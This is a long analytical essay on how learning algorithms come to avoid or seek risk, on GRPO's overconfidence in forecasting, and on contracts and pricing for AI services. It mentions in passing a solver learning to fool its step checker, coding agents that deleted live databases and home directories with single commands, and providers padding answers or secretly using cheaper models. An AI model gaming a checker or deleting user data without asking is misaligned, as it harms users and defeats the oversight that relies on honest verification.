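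Fan and colleagues then measured how well the model found the first mistake in a solution, or recognised that there was none. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A larger model trained on human step labels from PRM800K scored 56.5, but it had a different starting point. In a closer comparison, a related 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 with this method and 61.7 with step labels estimated from repeated attempts.

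The method works because checking the steps helps the model judge the answer. Fan and colleagues prove that the model's written reasoning must contain at least

H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R)

bits of information about which steps are valid. H(D | R) is the model's uncertainty about whether the answer is right before it starts reasoning. The term h(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e, where e is how often the final decision is wrong. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew which steps were valid.

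Suppose the model begins with even odds that the answer is right, which is one bit of uncertainty, and its final decision is wrong 10 percent of the time. If knowing which steps are valid settles whether the answer is right, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps' validity. If knowing this still leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the answer, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

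This second case is closer to many practical tasks, where a sound step can fail and a careless one can succeed. When Fan and colleagues tested the method on records of AI systems searching for information and using tools, accuracy at finding the first mistake rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. They trained only a checker, and a problem-solving model rewarded by it could still learn to produce steps that the checker wrongly accepts.

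## Learning algorithms that come to avoid risk

A learner with a risk-neutral objective can still behave as if it were risk-averse. If it stops trying options after poor results, it can end up choosing safe options over risky ones with equal or higher average payoffs. This behavior is the strongest challenge to the idea that designers can ignore the advice economists derived from risk aversion.

### The hot stove effect

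In 1996, James March found in simulations that learning from experience can lead to risk-averse choices and sometimes to risk-seeking ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the bias against risky and unfamiliar options the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark about a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

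The effect arises because a learner corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. If it overestimates an option, it keeps choosing it and soon finds out that the option is worse than it seemed. If it underestimates an option, it stops choosing it and gets no new evidence, so the mistake remains.

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner starts with the risky option and drops it for good once its average reward is no longer positive. Half of all learners lose on the first draw and stop. Half of the rest lose on the second, which brings their average to 0, so they stop too, and 1/4 of the original learners remain. These learners have a total reward of 2, so none of them can stop at the third draw. A quarter of them fall to 0 at the fourth, which leaves 3/16. After 100 draws, only about 4 percent are still choosing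 the risky option.

These learners lose nothing by choosing the safe option, because both options average 0. But suppose the risky option yields +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.2. Eighty percent of learners will still drop it eventually, and from then on they give up an average of 0.2 per round. No learner would drop an option that yielded exactly 0.2 every time, so the variance causes the loss.

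A more patient learner makes this mistake less often. If it tries the better option 100 times before judging it, the average is zero or negative only about 3 percent of the time. But a patient learner loses more when the risky option is bad. If that option averages −0.2, the impatient learner drops it after three tries on average and loses 0.6, while the patient one loses 20. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning reduces the bias against risky options but makes the learner more likely to persist with poor ones.

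In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell showed that even the best possible learning policy can lead a risk-neutral learner to favour a fixed payment over a gamble with the same expected value. A well-designed learner can therefore still have this bias.

The direction of the bias depends on the shape of the gamble. Denrell found that learners can come to seek risk when large losses are rare. For example, an option that pays +1 nine times in ten and −9 the rest of the time also averages 0, but 59 percent of learners see only gains in their first five tries and would still be choosing it, compared with 19 percent for the even gamble.

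The bias can appear even if the learner never abandons an option. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The rewards follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two rewards average +1, the expected average after all twelve is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the expected average after all three is −2/3, or about −0.67, because one later reward dilutes the first two much less than ten do.

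Across all such learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59 percent of estimates are negative. With a standard deviation of 5, the average error is five times as large. The error shrinks to zero as the learner collects more samples.

### Evidence from people

Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals and cites a study that used it to explain how much risk executives take. In simulations in *Learning to deal with risk*, models of how people learn from rewards also led, on average, to risk-averse choices.

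Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, reported two experiments in which the options' payoffs changed over time and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. Participants were more likely to choose the risky option just after losing on it than just after making a safe choice, whereas the learner in the example avoids the risky option after a loss.

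Biele and colleagues explain these choices by supposing that people rely on a few past experiences from similar situations. The payoffs also changed, which may have given participants a reason to retry a bad option in case it had improved. The experiments suggest that people don't always avoid an option after bad results. The arithmetic assumes a learner that does, so the experiments don't contradict it.

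### A theorem about ε-greedy

*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) proves that ε-greedy, a standard algorithm, can come to avoid risk almost completely. In each round t, the algorithm picks an option at random with probability ε_t, and otherwise picks the option with the highest average reward so far.

The theorem requires the exploration rate ε_t to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … grows without limit, as it does when ε_t = 1/t. It also requires that one option give a fixed reward at least as high as any other option's average, and that the rewards of the other options vary continuously and symmetrically around their averages. The probability that the algorithm chooses the fixed option then approaches one. By Haupt and Narayanan's definition, a risk-neutral algorithm would eventually choose options with the same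 average reward equally often. An earlier version of their paper, *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022), notes that the result also holds for rewards of +1 or −1.

The proof tracks X, the total reward so far from a risky option that averages 0, when the safe option always gives 0. If X is positive, the risky option has the better average so far, and the algorithm picks it with probability 1 − ε_t/2. If X is negative, the algorithm picks it with probability only ε_t/2. X changes only when the algorithm picks the risky option, so with ε_t = 0.01 it changes in about 199 rounds out of 200 when it is positive and in about one round out of 200 when it is negative. X therefore passes quickly through positive values and stays at negative ones for a long time.

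As training goes on, the time since X last crossed zero tends to grow without limit. If X is positive now, it must have stayed positive through nearly all of that time. For continuous, symmetric rewards, the probability of staying positive for n steps is about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6 percent for 100 steps and 0.56 percent for 10,000. As n grows, this probability approaches zero, and so does the probability that the algorithm favours the risky option.

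If the risky option is better on average, ε-greedy will eventually choose it, but this can take a very long time. Suppose there are two options, ε_t = 1/t, and the algorithm has wrongly settled on the safe one. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, it will try the risky option at random only about 3.5 times. In one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the algorithm still chose an inferior safe option more than half the time after 1,000 rounds.

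They also ran simulations in which every good option carried some risk. The algorithm chose the least variable option most often, but not always.

Haupt and Narayanan worry about lenders that use such algorithms. If applicants from a minority have more variable credit histories, a lender might keep rejecting them even though they are as likely to repay as the applicants it accepts. The lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

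### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction divides each reward by the square root of the algorithm's probability of choosing that option in that round. If the probability was 1 percent, the reward counts ten times as much. When X is negative, it still changes rarely, but by larger amounts, so its variance per round is the same as when X is positive.

They proved that this correction makes the algorithm risk-neutral if it explores enough and has two options, one that always returns 0 and one that averages 0. The correction worked in simulations with ε_t = t^−0.49, but with ε_t = 1/t the algorithm still favoured the safe option. Adding a third, worse option also brought the bias back.

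In a simulation, dividing by the probability itself overcorrected and made the algorithm favour the risky option, even though it gives an unbiased estimate of the average reward. An algorithm can therefore have unbiased estimates and still not make risk-neutral choices.

The second correction adds a bonus to each option's average,

ρ √(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, the bonus is about 1.7 for an option with 10 tries and about 0.2 for one with 900. An option that did badly at first therefore gets another chance. This correction works for any number of equally good options if ρ is large enough. With ρ = 0.02, the algorithm still favoured the safe option.

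### Language models and random outcomes

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which, unlike ε-greedy, don't keep an average reward for each option. In the earlier example with two actions, the average update was proportional to the difference between their average rewards. If a safe action and a risky one have the same average reward, the average update is zero. Chance can still move a particular model towards one of them, but the ε-greedy theorem doesn't apply to these methods.

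Random outcomes can distort the training of language models in another way. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no events. Each model output a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the outcome that occurred. This reward is highest on average when the forecast equals the event's true probability. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent scores −0.61 on average and one of 99 percent scores −1.39.

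In the first experiment, a very simple model forecast 10,000 artificial events in 20 categories, and each category had its own true probability. After training with GRPO, the model forecast 1 percent, the lowest value available, for every category with a true probability below one half, and 99 percent, the highest, for every category above one half. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B was trained on results from real experiments to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

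Bereket and Leskovec then removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They also tried two other policy-gradient methods without this division. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compares it with a learned prediction of the reward. The errors below are the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

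| Training method | Error on artificial events | Error on gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Removing the division almost eliminated the overconfidence. All four methods put their forecasts on the right side of 50 percent about equally often, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the problem.

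This happens because GRPO divides by a different number depending on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and half the answers in a group give a forecast of 70 percent while the other half give 90 percent. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.25 higher if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average, it therefore scores lower by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15.

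After the division, one forecast scores +1 and the other −1, whichever way the event turns out. The bolder one gets the +1 70 percent of the time, so its average score is +0.4 and training makes it more likely. In more varied groups, the division only partly erases the size of the loss, but it still underweights the penalty for overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec also found that the distortion grows as the model becomes more confident.

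Later work has found that the same division causes other distortions. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast world events, shows that it can make forecasts too bold or too cautious, or move probability from one outcome to another. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports a test in which the division shifted the balance between two answers at the end of training by up to 0.19. Both papers leave the division out of their own methods.

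### Why overconfidence is not risk aversion

A risk-averse forecaster would err in the opposite direction. A forecast of 50 percent carries no risk because it earns −0.69 whatever happens, so when the true chance is 70 percent, a risk-averse forecaster would choose a forecast between 50 and 70 percent. The model trained with GRPO moves towards 99 percent, which earns about −0.01 70 percent of the time and −4.6 the other 30 percent.

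This resembles a taste for risk, but it comes from the division rather than from a preference for variance. Suppose each answer in a group either makes a safe choice that yields 0 or takes a bet, and the bet has the same result for every answer that takes it. The division removes the size of the gain or loss, so only its sign matters. Training will then favour a bet that wins 1 seven times in ten and loses 4 otherwise, even though it loses 0.5 on average. It will disfavour a bet that wins 4 three times in ten and loses 1 otherwise, even though that bet gains 0.5 on average. For an even chance of +1 or −1, the average score is zero and training favours neither choice.

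The hot stove effect comes from too little evidence about options that did badly early on, so trying those options more can correct it. GRPO's distortion would remain even with more tries, because its average update points in the wrong direction.

### Risk attitudes that designers choose

Designers can also make a learner avoid or seek risk on purpose. A common method replaces the average return with

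(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where E is the average over the possible values of the return G. As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A negative λ makes the learner risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. With λ = −r, it is the same attitude to risk as in the linear model of pay.

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with a choice between a sure 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1. With λ = −1, the gamble is worth about −0.43, so the learner should take the sure 0. It would do so even if it knew the odds exactly, unlike a learner subject to the hot stove effect.

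Risk aversion can also come from the way a learner updates its estimates. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule that gives more weight to rewards below the current estimate than to rewards above it. With λ = −1 and a current estimate of 0, a reward of −1 moves the estimate 2.7 times as far as a reward of +1. The estimate settles at the value given by the formula if rewards follow a bell curve, but not in general. Udovichenko and colleagues designed their training method to remove that restriction while avoiding the numerical instability of some earlier methods.

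*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* uses a positive λ to make models explore more. In a small test with 100 actions, the policy began near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. With λ = 0 the policy stayed at 0.6, but with λ of 4 or more it found the best action. A very large λ slowed learning.

For language models, a positive λ shifts training towards hard questions. Without the division by the standard deviation, λ = 2 raises the score for a right answer from 0.75 to 0.92 when two of eight answers are right, and lowers it from 0.25 to 0.14 when six are right. In one comparison on six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy was 26.6 percent with GRPO and 28.6 percent with a positive λ. The chance that at least one of 32 answers was right rose from 45.3 to 48.3 percent.

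The risk here comes from variation in the model's own answers. If luck also affected the rewards, the objective could mislead the model. With λ = 2, an even chance of +1 or −1 is worth about 0.66 under this objective, so the model should prefer it to a sure 0.6, even though the gamble averages 0.

### A better algorithm or a better measure

A designer doesn't have to pay a learner a risk premium, even if it has come to avoid risk, so paying for inputs can't save the designer that premium. The learner's avoidance of risk can still hurt the designer by leading it to settle on a worse action.

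Rewarding the learner's choice instead of its outcome could prevent this if the designer knew the right choice. In the example where the risky option averages 0.2, a fixed reward for choosing it would stop bad luck from driving 80 percent of learners away. A designer who doesn't know which option is better could still help by measuring the luck and subtracting it from the reward, or by showing the learner what rewards the options it rejected would have given. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that seeing these forgone rewards increases risk taking.

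A designer can also change the algorithm, whereas an employer has to accept an employee's attitude to risk. In GRPO, the designer can leave out a division, although the division can speed up training on questions where the same answer always earns the same reward. In ε-greedy, the designer can add a bonus for options the learner has tried only a few times. Neither change requires anyone to watch or judge what the learner does.

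The bonus makes the learner spend more tries on options that may turn out to be bad. This hardly matters in a simulator, where a better algorithm is usually the easier remedy. But a lender loses money on every bad loan it makes to learn. It might do better to pay for a less noisy measure, such as a closer look at how each borrower manages money, so that it needs fewer trial loans. Learned risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for paying for inputs only where tries are expensive and the designer can recognise good conduct.

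## Who bears the risk when a learning system does not

A risk-neutral learner's objective counts only the average reward, so noisy rewards do not harm it by that standard. But developers pay for the training, users are affected by what the trained system does, and firms that sell AI work receive money for it. Any of them may be risk-averse, which could give someone a reason to pay for inputs.

### Developers and failed runs

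A developer needs more samples when rewards are noisy, and some training runs may fail. Suppose a run costs $1 million and one run in five fails. A developer who repeats failed runs until one succeeds spends $1.25 million on average. Now suppose that checking individual steps raises the cost of a run to $1.3 million and cuts the failure rate to one in twenty. A successful run then costs about $1.37 million on average, so a large company should not pay for the checking. A start-up with exactly $1.3 million might, because it can afford only one run and the checking raises its chance of success from 80 to 95 percent. It would be paying for inputs because of its own risk aversion, even though its learner is not risk-averse.

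### Users and rare losses

A policy trained on averages can also expose its users to risks they would not choose. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), coding agents erased companies' live databases and people's home directories in 2025 and 2026, each time with a single command.

Suppose an agent that never asks for confirmation saves $20 of a user's time per task, but destroys data worth $100,000 once in 10,000 tasks. The expected loss is $10 per task, so a learner trained to maximize average net savings will not ask. A company that runs a million tasks a year comes out about $10 million ahead, despite about a hundred such losses. A freelancer who runs a thousand tasks has nearly a 10 percent chance of a loss that could end the business.

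The developer could keep output pay and count each loss as $300,000, which would make asking worthwhile. But the agent would rarely encounter such a loss in training. If it practised on 5,000 tasks, there would be about a 61 percent chance that it encountered none. Rewarding the agent for asking before it deletes anything avoids this problem. This is input pay, and the user's risk aversion is part of the reason for it.

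In Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán consider what attitude to risk an AI agent should have. If the agent is a proxy for its user, it should take the risks the user would take, so the freelancer's agent should ask more often than the company's. If it is an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets its attitude to risk. Developers have their own interest in that choice, because a reckless agent can expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation. Clatterbuck and colleagues also examine how to fit an agent to its user, for example through prompts or a model of the user's preferences, and warn that some ways of finding out people's risk attitudes are much more reliable than others.

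Users can also pass the risk to an insurer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an insured voice agent that ElevenLabs launched in February 2026, after certification that included simulated attacks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes that insurers set premiums using records of what an agent did, and call in a person when the expected loss justifies the cost. Premiums set this way would depend on inputs, much as a home insurer might offer a discount for good locks.

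It is less clear how insurance would change the way firms supervise their agents. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates, with and without insurance, an AI market in which larger firms can absorb larger losses. But the simulation holds moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether insured firms become careless.

### Paying by the token

AI companies mostly charge by subscription or by the token. Charging by the token is input pay, because the customer pays for the amount of text the model processes, regardless of the quality of the answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that per-token pricing can reward a seller for wordy answers, while a subscription can reward it for cutting quality to save money.

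Suppose a seller charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to generate them. It earns 0.6 cents on an answer of 1,000 tokens, and 1.8 cents if the model pads the answer to 3,000. If the seller secretly switches to a model that costs $1 per million tokens to run, it earns 0.9 cents on the 1,000-token answer. Paying for inputs worked in the linear model because the principal could see the agent's effort. A token count is a distorted measure of effort, and the customer usually can't see which model produced the tokens.

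There is little evidence that sellers respond to these incentives. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, after the company let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. They note that such changes raise the provider's profit. But the changes also made answers faster, which many customers want.

Charging by the token also leaves most of the risk with the customer, who pays for failed answers and may not know how many tokens a hard task will need. Some sellers now take on that risk. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) describes a Salesforce customer-service agent that costs the client nothing unless it resolves an issue without human help. *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dalmia, 2026) warns that charging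 only for output can leave providers with catastrophic computing bills. Its alternative, adapted from natural gas contracts, adds together a charge for computing costs, a charge linked to value and a constant.

### A hidden choice of model

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse output pay for a seller who chooses which language model and how many tokens to use, both hidden from the client. The client sees only how many questions the seller answers correctly, and pays a share b of the value of the correct answers.

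A model that spends x tokens on a question reaches an accuracy of

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k sets how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the seller chooses x to maximise bq − cx. The seller adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns, which gives

x = (1/k) log(b/τ), with τ = c/(Mk).

If b is below τ, even the first token costs more than it earns, so the seller does nothing. Otherwise the client keeps

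(1 − b)q = M(1 − b)(1 − τ/b),

which is largest at b = √τ. With τ = 0.04, for example, the best piece rate is 0.2. Cheaper tokens lower τ, so the client can offer a smaller share.

This seller is risk-neutral, yet the best piece rate is well below 1 because the seller has limited liability and cannot pay the client for the job. Sreenivas and Larson show that if the seller could pay a fee, the best piece rate would be 1, as in the earlier sale of the job.

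When the seller can choose between two models, √τ may not be enough to make it use the more capable one, which usually costs more. The seller will use that model only if b exceeds a switching threshold. The table applies the formulas to two small Llama models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The larger model costs four times as much per token. Each model needs a fixed number of tokens before it gets anything right. The unit of money is the value of one percentage point of accuracy.

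| Piece rate | Model the seller uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Client keeps | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (√τ for the smaller model) | Smaller | 509 | 43% | 37.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.23 (√τ for the larger model) | Smaller | 604 | 46% | 35.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.37 (switching threshold) | Larger | 592 | 70% | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| 1, with a fee of 61.7 | Larger | 804 | 78% | 61.7 | 0 |

If the larger model were the only one, the client would offer a rate of 0.23. At that rate the seller prefers the smaller model, so the client has to offer 0.37 to get the larger one. A client who could see the model and the token count could pay the seller's costs directly and keep 61.7. Seeing the inputs is therefore worth 17.1 to the client, even though nobody is risk-averse. The seller's rent accounts for 14.0 of this, and the rest comes from better work.

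Sreenivas and Larson then tested whether a learning algorithm would find these thresholds. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm received a random piece rate, chose a model and a token limit, and earned a reward based on 16 real questions. For the two Llama models on MATH, it switched models at a piece rate of 0.41, where the theory predicted 0.37. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it switched at 0.63, where the theory predicted 0.59. When the theory predicted no switch, the algorithm stayed with one model. In the MATH tests, a second algorithm playing the client learned to offer close to the best piece rate.

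These results are better evidence for the formulas than for how a market behaves. Sreenivas and Larson set the larger model's cost themselves, usually so that a switch would occur. They also gave the seller's algorithm inputs based on their own solution, although a simpler algorithm behaved similarly after longer training. Language models asked to play the seller chose the larger Llama more often as the piece rate rose, but used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

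### Customers who can leave

Output pay can also fail when the customer may leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a customer who pays for each success but needs only one, such as a proof of a theorem. The seller receives a single payment however many attempts it makes, so it uses the model with the lowest cost per success. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61 percent of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus costs about 3.4 times as much per attempt, and so about 2.75 times as much per success. The seller will therefore use Sonnet, and the customer will need 2 attempts on average instead of 1.6. The extra failures may hardly matter to a customer who can recognise a success, but they would matter to one who relies on a fallible check.

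A contract that pays only if every task succeeds has the opposite weakness. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the seller receives nothing and so has no reason to use the better model. Velasevic and colleagues propose a payment based on a running statistical test, which compares how probable the results would be under each model. This payment makes the better model more profitable for the seller no matter when the customer leaves. The customer's maximum possible payment is higher when the two models are hard to tell apart.

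The client can also inspect the seller's work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) shows that this can eliminate moral hazard if an affordable inspection reveals which model the seller used. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment with a cheaper, partial check. The client paid 3 cents for any answer of at least 250 tokens. It compared each shorter answer with one from a costly model and paid 47 cents if the shorter answer compared well. The client did 14 percent better than with the best of the simpler contracts. The seller in the experiment chose only the model, but a real seller could also pad its answers to 250 tokens. Clients may also have little chance to use such contracts, because providers currently set most prices.

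### What the contract models assume about risk

In the models of Sreenivas and Larson and of Velasevic and colleagues, the seller maximises its expected profit and payments cannot be negative. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) makes the same two assumptions about a reinforcement learner that receives a new contract at every step. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) makes them in a model where the principal and the agent both learn. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also makes them, but mentions a 2022 result that lets a principal learn good contracts for risk-averse agents. When a model with these two assumptions favours inspection, the reason cannot be a risk premium.

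A risk-neutral learner can still lose money for its owner because its way of learning is predictable, rather than through bad luck. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can do nothing, pay 1/6 for an even chance of success, or pay 1/2 for certain success. Each round, it chooses whatever would have paid best over all past rounds. A success is worth 1 to the principal, who can earn at most 1/3 per round with a fixed contract. The principal can raise this average to 5/12 by paying slightly over 2/3 per success for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that. The agent keeps choosing the 1/6 option throughout the second half because that option would have paid well in the first, and it ends with almost nothing.

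Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos assume a risk-averse seller. In their model, the client can pay for the outcome and for recorded inputs such as hours, both of which are noisy measures of effort. Suppose r = 0.5, c = 1 and each measure has a variance of 4. The best contract then pays 0.25 per unit of each. If better monitoring cuts the variance of the outcome to 1, the best rates are 0.57 for the outcome and 0.14 for the inputs. Monitoring can't remove all the noise, because a client's sales may rise for reasons unrelated to the seller's work. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect contracts that pay for both to last wherever it is hard to tell who caused a result.

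If r, the seller's risk aversion, is zero, the two rates should add up to 1 and it doesn't matter how the client splits that total between them. In this model, then, there is a reason to choose a particular mixture only if the seller is risk-averse. The formal model also leaves out padding, which is the main objection to paying by the token.

### When the seller is small

A large AI company with many customers can absorb a failed job, but a small seller may not be able to. Suppose a seller with $40,000 takes a job that pays $20,000 for success and nothing for failure, with even odds. If the seller is as risk-averse as the chief executives that Albuquerque and colleagues studied, it would find a sure $9,000 about as attractive as the job. The risk premium is about $1,000, a tenth of the average pay. For a seller with $40 million, the premium would be about a dollar.

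The old argument for paying for inputs then applies. A client that can bear the risk could pay a fixed fee for the work, provided it can verify the model and the token count. The risk premium alone would justify spending up to about $1,000 on this verification.

The premium depends on how the seller's income is divided. If the same income came from a hundred independent jobs that paid $200 each for success, the total premium would be only about $10. But jobs that rely on the same model may not be independent, because a faulty update could make them all fail at once. A seller who serves a hundred clients with one model may therefore bear more risk than a seller with a hundred independent jobs.

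Employees can bear the risk too. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a firm that pays an AI provider 20 percent of the value of each verified fix and gives its employee a bonus of 10 percent. Under token pricing, the employee receives only a salary. The bonus gives the employee a reason to use the AI well, but it also makes the employee's income depend on chance in the AI's results, so the economists' original argument that risk aversion is a reason to pay for inputs applies to the employee.

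A seller's risk aversion affects its contract with the client, but it need not affect how anyone rewards the learner. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that treating AI agents as if they maximised money partly conflates them with the companies that provide them. Paying a company does not change its model until someone there retrains it or gives it different instructions. A risk-averse seller might train its model with a risk-sensitive objective, but it could instead buy insurance or ask for a fixed fee and leave the training unchanged.

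### Whether the learner has anything at stake

A training reward is not income, so noise in it cannot make a learner poorer. The noise could still matter if AI systems can be harmed, which people dispute. Anthropic wrote in the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, quotes this in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) and replies that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He argues that a system trained to believe it might have rights could become impossible to control. In a podcast interview, he again opposed protecting models' welfare, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

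Even if Suleyman is wrong, noisy rewards would harm a learner only if its welfare depended on them. But the reward is used only in the calculation that adjusts the policy, and a language model may never process that number the way it processes a prompt.

The system's welfare would also have to respond unevenly to gains and losses. If a reward of +1 did as much good as a reward of −1 did harm, an even chance of either would be no worse on average than a steady 0. If −1 did twice as much harm as +1 did good, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average, so variance would matter even though the average reward was the same. Someone might also object to variance as unfair. If each training attempt were a separate subject, one attempt's good luck would not make up for another's bad luck.

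It is also unclear which number would count. Under GRPO's rescaling, grader errors can create differences in a group of answers whose rewards would otherwise have been equal. In other groups, they change which answers get high scores but not the overall spread of scores.

If the original rewards were what mattered, the designer could divide them all by 100. The rewards would then have a hundredth of the spread, but the model would learn exactly as before because GRPO's rescaling would cancel the change.
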